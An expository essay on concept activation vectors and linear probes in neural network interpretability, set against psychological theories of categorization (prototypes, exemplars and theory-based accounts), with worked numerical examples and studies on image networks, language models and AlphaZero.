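# Concepts Defined by Example Sets: The Model's Categories or the Analyst's?

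## How a set of examples becomes a concept in an explanation

Concept-based explanation methods describe what a neural network does in terms people already use, such as "striped", "female" or "true", instead of pixels or the network's internal numbers. Many of these methods define a concept by example. Suppose a network classifies photographs, with "zebra" as one of the classes, and an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to its zebra classifications. The network's training labels covered animals and objects but not stripes, so the analyst collects pictures of striped things, runs them through the network, and looks for a pattern in its internal numbers that distinguishes these pictures from others. The analyst then measures whether more of that pattern would raise the network's zebra output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced this procedure in *Interpretability Beyond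 Feature Attribution* as Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), and much later work builds on it.

### Activations and linear classifiers

A neural network computes in stages called layers. The first layer of an image network computes numbers from the pixels, and each later layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The last layer produces one number for each class, called the class's logit, and the class with the largest logit is the network's answer. Each number in a layer comes from one unit, and the numbers a layer produces for a picture are the picture's activations at that layer. The units of an image network often form a grid with many channels at each position, and Kim and colleagues put them all into a single list. A layer 14 units wide, 14 high and 512 channels deep gives a list of 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 numbers. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet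 of paper and three fix a point in a room, 100,352 numbers fix a point in a space of 100,352 dimensions. Every picture therefore has a place in that space, and one can ask where the striped ones lie.

A linear classifier divides such a space with a flat boundary. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and answers "striped" if the sum is above a threshold and "not striped" if it is below. The boundary is a straight line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more than three. Training adjusts the weights until the boundary separates the examples as well as it can. Together, the weights define an arrow at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side. This arrow is called the boundary's normal.

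The classifier is deliberately simple because a more powerful one might learn to identify striped pictures from activations that hold the information only in a tangled form. A flat boundary has to rely on a separation that the layer has already made. But when the space has far more dimensions than there are examples, a flat boundary can separate almost any two sets of training pictures, even two random ones. The classifier's accuracy is therefore meaningful only on pictures that the analyst kept out of the training.

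### The TCAV procedure

The analyst starts with two sets of pictures. The positive set shows the concept, for example stripes on shirts, wallpaper and fish. The negative set usually consists of random photographs. Good positive examples take work to find, and the sets tend to be small. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, a mathematical study of the method, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) give an average of about 50 examples per concept in Broden, a collection of labelled images that many analysts use. Kim and colleagues sometimes used fewer. They took 30 pictures of each concept from a search engine to find out what mattered to a network's "dumbbell" class, and "arms" came out as more important than the other concepts they tried.

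The analyst runs both sets through the unchanged network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The normal to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the positive examples, is the concept activation vector (CAV), written v. Some variants don't use a classifier. *ConEx* (2026), a method for marking the image regions that matter to a prediction, subtracts the average activations of the negative set from those of the positive set.

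The negative set shapes v as much as the positive set does. Kim and colleagues used this in what they call relative CAVs. A relative CAV for stripes uses dotted and meshed textures as the negative set, so v represents whatever distinguishes stripes from dots and meshes. If the negatives are random photographs, v may also represent anything else that striped pictures share and random photographs lack.

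With a direction for "striped" in hand, the analyst turns to the zebras. Let f(x) stand for the activations that a picture x produces at the chosen layer, and h for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the zebra logit. Now move the activations a tiny distance ε along v and see how fast the logit changes:

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists, for each activation, how fast the zebra logit rises as that activation grows. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If S is positive, a small step in the "striped" direction raises the zebra logit for that picture, and if S is negative, the step lowers it. S is a single number for a whole picture and a named concept. Saliency maps, an older kind of explanation, also use derivatives, but with respect to single pixels, so the analyst gets a map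 of bright and dark spots for one picture and has to guess what the spots have in common.

The TCAV score is the share of pictures in the class for which S is positive. A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take a layer with only two units, a CAV v = (0.8, 0.6), and four pictures of zebras:

| Zebra picture | Gradient ∇h | S = ∇h · v | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.8 | yes |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.28 | yes |
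| 3 | (−0.3, 0.1) | −0.24 + 0.06 = −0.18 | no |
| 4 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4 | yes |

Three of the four products are positive, so the score is 0.75. A score near 1 means that the step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for nearly every zebra. A score near 0 means that it almost never does, and a score around 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

The score counts only the sign of each product, so picture 1, with a product of 0.8, counts no more than picture 2, with 0.28. If the gradient for picture 3 were (−0.3, 0.41), its product would be 0.006 and the score would be 1. With (−0.3, 0.39), the product would be −0.006 and the score would drop to 0.75. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) treats this jump as a basic flaw, because v shifts a little whenever the analyst draws new random pictures, and that can change the sign of any product close to zero. The paper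 replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, so that a product close to zero adds about half a count whether it is positive or negative.

A more serious worry is that the procedure always returns a CAV and a score, even if an analyst gives it thirty random photographs labelled "striped". Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV repeatedly, typically 500 times, each time against a fresh batch of random negatives. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than the scatter in the scores would explain. They also halve the usual threshold for significance (a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses) and discard any CAV that fails. In the zebra experiments, the test rejected "dotted", which had scored high in one of the layers.

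Repeating the run matters because, as Wenkmann and Garreau warn, the same network and concept may give a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved that the CAV converges as the number N of random pictures grows, with its variance shrinking in proportion to 1/N. The score often does not converge, because some pictures in the class have products close to zero, and these keep changing sign however precise the CAV becomes. Averaging over s separate runs helps, since the variance of the average falls as 1/s. For a stable score, they therefore recommend many runs with a modest number of random pictures in each, rather than one run that uses them all.

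Even so, a CAV can pass the test with an average score only slightly different from 0.5. If the scores from 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of their average is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5. The test also replaces only the negatives. The positive pictures are the same in all 500 runs, so if they share sharp contrast as much as stripes, the confusion will affect every run and the scores will still agree very closely.

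### The same recipe on language models

Language models turn text into activations layer by layer, much as image networks do with pictures, and analysts now apply the same method to them with sentences as the examples. The classifier is usually called a concept probe. It is small, and an analyst trains it on a model's activations to tell examples of a concept from non-examples. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a single direction for truth in Qwen3-32B, using four sets of 354 statements about cities and Spanish–English translations. Two of the sets consisted of negations. On 200 new statements, tried in each of 15 models, the direction reached an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained a probe for toxic language on each of a model's 34 layers,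 using the model's own replies as examples. A reply counted as toxic if a separate toxicity classifier scored it 0.5 or higher, so the category came from a second model.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built example sets for the more abstract concepts of ambition, envy, democracy and investigation, with between 8,296 and 15,350 texts in each. They had a language model write the texts in pairs patterned on sentences from old books, one text with the concept and one without, so that the two would differ in little else. In one pair for ambition, Jake aims "to reach a million followers this year", while Sarah merely needs her followers to see something. They then prompted the language model again to check the labels against a written definition of the concept. This method takes much more care than collecting thirty pictures with a search engine, and it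 builds the analyst's definition into every example.

### Extension and intension

Philosophers since Gottlob Frege have distinguished a concept's extension from its intension. The extension is the collection of things the concept applies to, so the extension of "striped" is all striped things. The intension is the concept's meaning, which determines which things it applies to. Two concepts can have the same extension but different intensions. For example, if every creature with a heart also has kidneys, and vice versa, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" have the same extension but different meanings.

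Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, applies the distinction to TCAV. The method defines a concept by its extension, but in practice uses only a very small part of it, since nobody can collect all striped things. A partial extension does not determine the concept's meaning. Thirty pictures of striped fabric are examples of "striped", but also of "fabric", "regular pattern" and "strong contrast", and nothing in the pictures shows which name is right.

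The names given to published example sets can fit loosely. Kim and colleagues' code page describes learning a "gender" concept from a few examples of "female" and of something else, though "female" would suit the result at least as well. Captum's *TCAV NLP*, a tutorial for a widely used software library, uses a concept called "positive adjectives" to test a model that classifies film reviews. The sample it prints contains "so good" and "fantastic", but also "love it", which is not an adjective, and "grotesque", which is hardly positive. The tutorial leaves users to decide what belongs in a concept.

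The difficulty is subtler with better examples. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements, with near-perfect results from the fourth layer on. Yet from layer 4 to layer 10, the same probes marked true negated statements as false and false ones as true. The positive training examples were all true statements, but perhaps they were also all statements whose terms belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do. "Paris is not in France" keeps those terms together but is false. The probes for harmful requests in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) had a similar problem. They flagged between 29% and 42% of one collection's harmless prompts, which only sounded harmful. The analysts named the direction "harmful", but part of what it picks up is alarming wording.

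The vectors can still be useful. A CAV is a direction in a network's activations, and a TCAV score describes how the network's output changes along it. But the vector's label comes from the person who chose the examples. When an explanation ends with "the model relies on stripes", what justifies attributing that category to the model?

Researchers have given three kinds of answer. Kim and colleagues treat a CAV as a translation between the space of a model's activations and a space of human concepts. On this view, a good set of examples finds a category that the model has. Räz supplies the main argument for the opposing view, that the examples never settle the meaning and the analyst reads a familiar category into the network. Where people see an aeroplane, for example, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with bars across it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey,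 Batson and colleagues (2025) suggest that models may have concepts of their own that people do not yet have examples of or a name for. A probe would miss these concepts, because somebody has to think of a concept before collecting examples of it.

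## How people categorize: prototypes, exemplars and theories

Psychologists have faced a similar question about people. A child who points at a robin and says "bird" is correct, but that answer doesn't show how the child tells birds from other things. The child may know a definition, have a general impression of birds, remember particular birds, or have some idea of what makes an animal a bird. Each possibility corresponds to a psychological account of concepts, and the accounts differ on which unfamiliar animals the child should call birds.

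### Definitions and typicality

From antiquity until about 1970, most philosophers and psychologists took a concept to be a definition. On this classical view, a concept consists of features that are singly necessary and jointly sufficient, meaning that every member of the category has each feature and anything that has all of them is a member. Smith and Medin (1981), in *Categories and Concepts*, give the example of a square, which is a closed figure with four equal sides and four equal angles. Without the condition on angles, the definition would include every rhombus. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), experimenters from the 1950s on built artificial categories of this kind, such as "all red triangles", and measured how fast people discovered the rule.

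People judge some fruits to be better examples of fruit than others, which would not be expected if the concept were a definition that all fruits meet equally. An item's typicality is how good an example it is of its category. In 1973, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate six items from each of eight categories from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one). *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) reproduces her results for fruit. Apples scored 1.3, plums, pineapples and strawberries 2.3, figs 4.7 and olives 6.2. In a larger study, *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (Rosch, 1975), 209 students rated 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, including birds, tools and furniture. Her instructions explained that a retriever is a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese a less doggy one, even for someone who would rather own a Pekinese.

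Besides appearing in ratings, typicality predicts how people perform on tasks with right and wrong answers. People confirm that an apple is a fruit faster than they confirm that a pomegranate is, and they make fewer mistakes with typical members. Typicality also affects inference. People who learn that robins have more potassium in their blood than humans readily conclude that all birds do. OECS reports that they are slower to draw this conclusion when told the same fact about penguins.

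Two findings count against a defense of definitions that Laurence and Margolis discuss, which suggests that atypical members may take longer to check against a definition because they have more features. If chickens had more features to check than robins, people should also take longer to decide that a chicken is not a fish than that a robin is not a fish, but they don't. People also usually list fewer features for atypical members than for typical ones.

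Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tried to explain why an apple is a better example of a fruit than an olive. They took up Ludwig Wittgenstein's suggestion that the things a word applies to need not all share a feature. They may resemble each other like the items AB, BC, CD and DE, where each shares a letter with its neighbour but no letter appears in all of them. Rosch and Mervis gave 400 students the names of everyday objects and 90 seconds per object to list its attributes. Each of six categories had 20 objects, and 20 students described each object. An attribute's weight was the number of objects in the category that had it, and an object's family resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' weights. If 12 of the 20 vehicles had wheels, for example, each of those 12 would get 12 points for its wheels.

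Objects with higher scores tended to be more typical, with rank correlations ranging from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. But only four of the six categories had an attribute that all 20 members shared, and each of those had just one. Even the shared attributes often couldn't define the category, since "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of bread.

Students who heard about these results still felt sure that the members of each category had a lot in common. Rosch and Mervis attributed this to people thinking of typical members, which do share many attributes. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, and the five least typical shared only two. For fruit, the numbers were 16 and none. Someone who hears "fruit" and thinks of apples and oranges will find many common features and may mistake them for features of all fruit. Anyone who collects only typical examples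 of a concept could make the same mistake.

Typical members also have weaker ties to other categories. When 400 more students named three categories for each object, the more typical the object was, the more the expected category dominated their answers, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.83. Because people had known these categories since childhood, the correlations can't show that shared attributes cause typicality. Rosch and Mervis therefore also made up categories of letter strings, whose overlap they could control. Strings that shared more with their own category and less with its rival were easier to learn, and people later identified them faster and rated them as more typical.

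### Prototypes

What do people store that makes them respond in this way? Rosch herself was cautious, and warned in *Principles of Categorization* (1978) that her principles were not a model of how adults process categories in their minds. Others took that step. On the prototype account, a person stores a summary of a category and accepts new items that are similar enough to the summary. If the members are points x₁ to xₙ on some scale, the simplest summary is their average:

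m = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

The closer a new item x lies to a category's average m, the more typical it is of that category. If there are several categories, x goes to the one with the nearest average.

The best-known evidence comes from a 1968 experiment by Michael Posner and Steven Keele. They started with a few patterns of dots, the prototypes, and made distorted copies of each by moving every dot a little at random. People learned to sort the copies by the prototype each came from, without ever seeing the prototypes themselves. When tested, they sorted the prototypes better than new distortions and almost as well as the copies they had practised on. Posner and Keele concluded that people had worked out the average of each category while learning its members.

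Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth found a similar result in a 1977 experiment, described in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026). The 108 participants learned to assign descriptions of fictional people to two clubs by age, education and marital status. They classified each club's prototype most accurately, even if they had not seen it during training, and their accuracy fell as more features differed from the prototype. Seeing a description ten times instead of once made participants more likely to recognize it but made no difference to how they classified it.

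Dot positions can be averaged, but for birds it is more practical to list common features and measure similarity by counting the features a bird has and subtracting the ones it lacks. Laurence and Margolis work through an example with six features: flies, sings, lays eggs, is small, nests in trees and eats insects. A robin has all six and scores 6. A chicken has only one, laying eggs, so it scores 1 − 5 = −4. If a person checks features one after another and answers "yes" as soon as the running total passes some threshold, a robin reaches the threshold sooner than a less typical bird, which would explain the faster answers. Atypical birds also need more checks, which leaves more chances for error.

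The two kinds of summary can differ. OECS points out that robins are highly typical birds but hardly average ones. A prototype made of features also leaves open which features to include and how much weight to give each, and these choices matter a great deal.

### Exemplars

A person could produce many of these results without storing any summary. On the exemplar account, people remember individual members of a category and judge a new item by its similarity to all of them. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) explain in *Exemplars in Disguise* that a robin then seems more birdlike than a chicken because it resembles most of the birds a person remembers. Posner and Keele's prototypes would likewise be easy to sort because each one resembles all the copies made from it.

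Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed an account of this kind, the context model, in 1978. Robert Nosofsky extended it in the 1980s into the generalized context model, which is still the standard form. The similarity of an item x to a category A is a sum over the remembered members a of A:

S(x, A) = Σ exp(−c × d(x, a))

Here d(x, a) is the distance between the item and the member, and c determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. An exact match contributes 1, and a distant member contributes almost nothing. A person chooses between categories A and B by comparing the two sums, and the probability of answering "A" is S(x, A) / (S(x, A) + S(x, B)). Nosofsky also let attention stretch or shrink the dimensions, so that a difference in colour can count for more than a difference in size.

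The two accounts part ways when a category has no members near its centre. Suppose a bus company offers cheap fares to children and pensioners. The average passenger with a cheap ticket might be 40 years old, but a 40-year-old pays full fare. For a case with easier numbers, take a category with members at 0, 1, 9 and 10 on a line, and compare a new item at 5 with one at 0.5:

| | Item at 5 | Item at 0.5 |
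|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average, 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Distances from the four members | 5, 4, 4, 5 | 0.5, 0.5, 8.5, 9.5 |
| Summed similarity with c = 1 | 0.05 | 1.21 |

The prototype rule makes the item at 5 a perfect example and the item at 0.5 a poor one. Under the exemplar rule, the item at 0.5 is about 24 times as similar to the category, because it has two close neighbours and the item at 5 has none. But this order depends on c. With c = 0.01, similarity fades so slowly that all four members count almost equally, and the sums become 3.824 for the item at 5 and 3.818 for the item at 0.5. A person whose memories were this hard to distinguish would rank the items as if they had stored an average, so an experimenter has to estimate c as well to tell the two accounts apart.

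Medin and Schaffer tested the difference in an experiment with 32 participants. The items were geometric figures that varied in form, size, colour and position. Each feature had two possible values, so four binary digits can describe a figure. Category A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111. Category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The most typical figure for A would be 1111. It shares three features with 1110 but only two with 1010, so 1110 should be the easier of the two on the prototype account.

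On the exemplar account, neighbours matter more. The figure 1010 differs in one feature from two other members of A and from no member of B, while 1110 differs in one feature from one other member of A and two members of B. Medin and Schaffer multiplied similarity by a fraction for each mismatch, which is equivalent to using the exponential formula with distance as the number of mismatches. With 0.3 as the fraction for all four features, the summed similarity of 1010 is 1.654 to A and 0.297 to B, which gives a 0.85 probability of a correct answer. For 1110, the sums are 1.570 and 0.635, and the probability is 0.71. The participants did better on 1010, as the exemplar account predicts.

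In 1998, J. David Smith and John Paul Minda concluded that people rely on something like a prototype early in learning and on remembered exemplars later. In one of their experiments, 16 people sorted 14 six-letter nonsense words into two categories and received feedback after each answer. Each position in a word could hold one of two letters. Each category had a prototype, five words that differed from it by one letter, and an exception that shared only one letter with it and five with the other prototype. People went through the list 40 times. At first they sorted the exceptions into the wrong category, as someone relying on prototypes would, and they made no progress on them for the first 12 rounds. They then improved slowly, and from about the halfway point they sorted most of the exceptions correctly.

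In 2026, few researchers insist that people use only prototypes or only exemplars. MacLellan and colleagues built a program that arranges examples in a tree, with single items at the tips and summaries of groups higher up, and uses both to sort a new item. The program reproduced Medin and Schaffer's results and the shift that Smith and Minda observed. But the timing of the shift depended on a setting that MacLellan and colleagues fixed at 2 because that value showed the effect. With values below 0.6, the program sorted even the exceptions correctly from the start. So one mechanism can behave in both ways, but the simulation doesn't explain why people shift when they do.

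Behaviour over time is an uncertain guide to how a learner represents categories. Houghton and Kapatsinski simulated learners that stored the usage of each verb separately and had no representation of verb classes. They then applied criteria that another study had used to argue that a language model learns classes before individual verbs. One of the simulated learners appeared to learn classes first in 85% of 5,400 runs. This happened because the criteria counted classes as learned once verbs differed more between classes than within them, however small the differences were, but required individual verbs to differ by a fixed amount. They also doubt that it always makes sense to ask whether a learner uses prototypes or exemplars. If the same connection weights hold what a learner knows about a verb and about its class, there may be no separate prototype and exemplars to find.

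### Theories

Prototypes and exemplars both rely on similarity, and similarity depends on which features count. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made this objection in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985). Plums and lawnmowers have endlessly many properties in common, since both weigh less than 1,000 kilograms, less than 1,001 kilograms, and so on. Nobody groups them together, because these properties don't seem to matter. On Murphy and Medin's theory-based account, people's beliefs about causes, functions and hidden nature hold a category together. Such a theory can be rough. A child who thinks that birds have wings so that they can fly has a reason to treat wings as more important than eyes, although every bird has both.

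People can use these beliefs to classify things that resemble no earlier example. When a guest at a party jumps into the pool fully clothed, the others may decide that he is drunk. They probably wouldn't list jumping into pools clothed as a feature of drunk people, but drunkenness would explain the jump. Context can even reverse a judgment of similarity. OECS describes an experiment in which people judged grey to be closer to white than to black for hair, but closer to black than to white for clouds, presumably because they associated grey hair with ageing and grey clouds with storms.

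Lance Rips looked for cases in which people judge similarity and category membership differently. In a study published in 1989, he asked people about a round object three inches across, too large for an American quarter and too small for a normal pizza. Quarters are all minted at the same size, while pizzas can be almost any size. One group judged which of the two the object was more similar to, and tended to choose the quarter. Another group judged which it was more likely to be, and tended to choose the pizza.

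Defenders of similarity had two replies. Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the experiment in 1994 and found the difference only when people had to think aloud. When people decided silently, their choices followed similarity, so they may reason about the mint only on request and normally sort things another way. The other reply is that a similarity model can account for how much a category varies. Suppose quarters are one inch across with a spread of 0.01 inches, and pizzas are ten inches across with a spread of three. The three-inch object is then 200 spreads away from a quarter but only 2.3 from a pizza, so a similarity rule that measures distance in spreads also classifies it as a pizza. This works, but it supports part of Murphy and Medin's point, because people have to know how much quarters vary and could not see that in a single quarter.

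In experiments he reported in 1989, Frank Keil told children a story in which doctors shaved a raccoon, dyed its fur black with a white stripe down the back, and sewed a sac of smelly liquid into its body. He then asked whether the animal was now a raccoon or a skunk. The youngest children, kindergartners, mostly answered "skunk", but older children increasingly said it was still a raccoon. When the story was about a coffeepot turned into a bird feeder, children of all ages accepted the change. The older children apparently believed that an animal's kind depends on something an operation can't alter, but that an object's kind depends on what it is for.

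Laurence and Margolis use similar cases against the prototype account. Most adults would agree that a tame, toothless, albino tiger with three legs is a tiger and that a convincing toy isn't, although the toy looks much more like a typical tiger. A similarity theorist can get the right answers by adding "has tigers for parents" to the list of features and giving it a large weight. But the theorist then has to explain the weight, and the obvious explanation is that people hold a belief about biology. Not everyone holds this belief firmly. When James Hampton and colleagues repeated another of Rips's experiments in 2007, with animals whose looks and behaviour had changed, they found that people differed greatly in how they classified the animals.

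### What typicality can prove

Graded ratings don't show that a category lacks a definition, because people also give them for categories that have one. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, found this with odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures. People rated 8 as a better even number than 34, and they were quicker to confirm that typical members belonged, just as they are with fruit. In a further experiment, new participants first said whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. They answered that a number is either odd or not, but still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

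This result shows that graded ratings don't imply a graded category. People can rate 8 as a better example of an even number than 34 while knowing that both are even. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that a concept has a core that determines membership and a separate procedure for quick identification. People identify most grandmothers by grey hair and glasses, but whether a woman is a grandmother depends on whether her children have children. Typicality would then be evidence about the identification procedure. A weakness of this proposal, as Laurence and Margolis note, is that for most categories nobody has found the definition that the core is supposed to contain.

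People can also know a definition but fail to apply it consistently, and their typicality ratings can reflect this. OECS cites experiments in which people rated a triangle with three unequal sides as less typical than one with equal sides, and were more likely to deny that it was a "real" triangle and that its angles added up to 180 degrees.

In the 1980s Lawrence Barsalou studied ad hoc categories, which people put together for some purpose, such as "things to take from one's home in case of a fire". He found that people rate the members of such categories from good to poor as readily as they rate birds, even though they are unlikely to have known the categories for long. Graded ratings therefore don't show that a person had the category before the experimenter mentioned it. The ratings depend on the goal, so the best things to rescue are valuable and irreplaceable, and the best examples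 of "things not to eat on a diet" have the most calories. A very high-calorie chocolate cake is a very typical member of the diet category, though it is nowhere near the average.

Typicality in this sense can also differ from how strongly an example supports conclusions about its category. In *What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?*, Rein, Goldwater and Markman compared ideal and average members of natural and artificial categories. People drew stronger conclusions about a whole category from an average member, even when they rated the ideal one as more typical. A rating of how good an example is can thus combine at least two things, closeness to the average and closeness to an ideal, and an experimenter can't tell from the rating alone which one a person had in mind.

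Typicality ratings presuppose that an item belongs to the category. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) instead asked people to decide whether it does. Thirty students answered yes or no to 540 pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit", twice, in separate sessions, while a different group rated typicality. Everyone agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers aren't. The students disagreed with each other about items of middling typicality, such as bookends, and often reversed their own earlier answers on them. On some pairs, 47% of the answers went against the majority. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries.

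Hampton, in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, later used the same data to defend the prototype account. If people accept whatever is similar enough to a prototype, the share of "yes" answers should rise steadily with typicality, and Hampton found a strong relation between the two. There were systematic exceptions, some of which he traced to the typicality ratings. These were affected by how familiar people were with an item and by associations with the category that were unrelated to membership. The fuzziness may also have different sources in different categories. The psychologist Malt suggests that people doubt whether a television is furniture because such categories have no sharp boundaries, while concepts of natural kinds have something more like a core.

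Borderline items therefore make it harder to find out what category a person has. A single answer about bookends is almost noise, and an experimenter who treats one student's answer as correct imposes a boundary that the next student, or the same student a month later, may not accept.

### How to test whether someone has a category

Suppose a child has learned to call robins, sparrows and blackbirds "birds" and cats "not birds". Almost any account of categorization could explain this, since the child could be relying on a definition, an average of the examples, a few remembered examples, a belief about animals, or just small size. To find out which, we would have to test the child on less obvious cases.

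They also have to allow for mistakes. Laurence and Margolis describe a woman in the jungle who takes a vine for a snake. If her concept of a snake covered whatever she reacts to as a snake, the vine would count as a snake and she would not be mistaken. To identify a person's category, then, an experimenter needs to know which things the person accepts and also which answers the person would withdraw after a closer look.

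On the classical view, the child has the category "bird" if a single set of conditions determines all the child's answers. The experimenter should ask about animals that meet the conditions but seem unlike birds, such as penguins, and animals that seem like birds but fail one condition, such as bats. The child may be slower with penguins, but on reflection should accept them and reject the bats.

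On the prototype account, the child should accept a new bird more readily the closer it is to the average of the examples, and should do well on a very typical bird that was never among them. The child can reject penguins and still have a category of birds. To test the exemplar account, the experimenter would teach the child one odd bird, say an ostrich, and then show an emu. If the child remembers the ostrich, the child should accept the emu much more readily and judge robins almost as before. If the child stores only an average, one ostrich among many small birds will barely change it, and the emu will still seem a poor example of a bird.

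Testing the theory-based account requires changes to the animal itself. The experimenter can keep a robin's origin and insides the same and change everything the child can see, or keep its appearance and tell the child that it is a machine. A child with a biological idea of birds should still call the disguised robin a bird and stop calling the machine one. The child should also be able to give some reason for the difference, even a crude one, such as that the robin came out of an egg.

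## The view that example sets find categories the model has

An experimenter who runs such tests on a child assumes that the child has some category to find. Kim and colleagues make a similar assumption about neural networks. They treat a model's state as a point in a space E_m, whose axes are things such as pixels and activations. People work in another space, E_h, whose axes are concepts they understand. An interpretation is a function g: E_m → E_h that translates a state of the model into a description in human terms.

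Nobody can write down the axes of E_h, so each example set has to work like a dictionary entry, pairing a human word with the activations that the examples produce.

The case for this view is that a linear probe can add very little. If the probe can tell striped from unstriped pictures it hasn't seen before, the activations that the network formed for its task must already separate them. The analyst only supplies the word "striped" for a distinction that was already there.

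The boundary could still follow either stripes or something that often accompanies them. Kim and colleagues ran several tests of whether CAVs match the concepts they are named after.

### Tests on image networks

Kim and colleagues first ranked pictures from outside the example sets by the cosine similarity between their activations and a CAV, which is highest when the two point the same way. Among pictures of stripes, the three most similar to a CAV for "CEO" showed pinstripes, perhaps because chief executives wear pinstriped suits and ties. Among pictures of neckties, the three most similar to a CAV for "model women" showed women in neckties, which fit the concept well. The pinstripes suggest that the "CEO" CAV captured clothes as well as people, and Kim and colleagues recommend ranking pictures this way to reveal biases in an example set.

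A ranking can look right by luck, so Kim and colleagues also built a case with a known answer. They trained four networks to recognize zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with a word written on them. For one network the word always named the right class, and for the others they replaced some or all of the words with random ones. A network could learn to use the picture, the word or both. To see which it had learned, they removed the words and measured how far accuracy fell.

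All four networks still recognized cabs well without the captions. For cucumbers, the networks trained with less reliable captions were more accurate. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. For cabs, the picture scored above the caption in every network, and for cucumbers, the picture's score rose as the captions became less reliable. Kim and colleagues then showed 50 people saliency maps from two of the networks and asked how much the picture and the caption had mattered. People identified the right answer from the maps only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

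This is good evidence that TCAV can compare the importance of two concepts. It is weaker evidence about whether a network has a concept at all, because the example set for the picture concept consisted of the class's own pictures. The networks had already learned to tell cabs from cucumbers through their training labels, whereas no network had comparable training on chief executives.

A medical test closer to ordinary use involved a network that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). At grade 4, the signs that doctors look for had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. At grade 1, a type of aneurysm also scored high, although doctors treat it as a sign of a higher grade. The network often misgraded mild cases as moderate, as one would expect if it gave these aneurysms too much weight. The doctor Kim and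 colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the network to give them less weight at grade 1.

Here a human concept helped explain an error that the analysts could observe independently. Anything that usually accompanies the aneurysms could have produced the same score, but the agreement between score and error is unlikely to be an accident of the example set.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

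Image classifiers learn from labels that people chose, so it may be unsurprising that they contain human categories. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human concepts in a network that had never seen human data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself. It plays better than any person by combining a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. McGrath and colleagues studied only the network, without the search.

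They defined a concept as a function that assigns a number to any chess position. Some functions came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and measured things like piece mobility, king safety and the overall balance of the position. They wrote another 116 themselves for forks, pins and other specific features. Because a computer could label positions automatically, they could train probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games.

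McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept at each of 20 layers and at many stages of AlphaZero's training. Each probe was a weighted sum of the 16,384 activations in one layer, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. They scored most probes by r², the share of the variation in a concept's value that a probe predicts on new positions. An r² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and always guessing the average gives 0.

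The r² for Stockfish's overall score was very low at first, began to rise substantially after 16,000 training steps, and passed 0.75 in the tenth layer by step 64,000. Probe accuracy for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing fast. A probe on the later layers could predict with high accuracy whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. A second training run from scratch gave very similar results. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), the journal version, reports "many strong correspondences" between human concepts and the network's activations.

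In principle, the input already contains everything about a position, and no layer can add to it, but a layer can put that information into a form that a simple probe can read. McGrath and colleagues compare the input to an image with scrambled pixels, which holds the same information as the original but is much harder for people to understand. They therefore trained the same probes on the raw input, and for many concepts these did worse than probes on the activations. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, to check that a probe could not succeed on an arbitrary target. For some concepts, such as the number of pieces, the activations gave no advantage because any probe can read the concept directly from the board.

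A probe trained to reproduce Stockfish's score also made errors that showed where AlphaZero's evaluation apparently differed. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions with the largest errors. In all 12 of those where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its score for a single position need not account for a capture on the next move. AlphaZero stops its search at a fixed depth, so it benefits from a network whose evaluation accounts for the capture.

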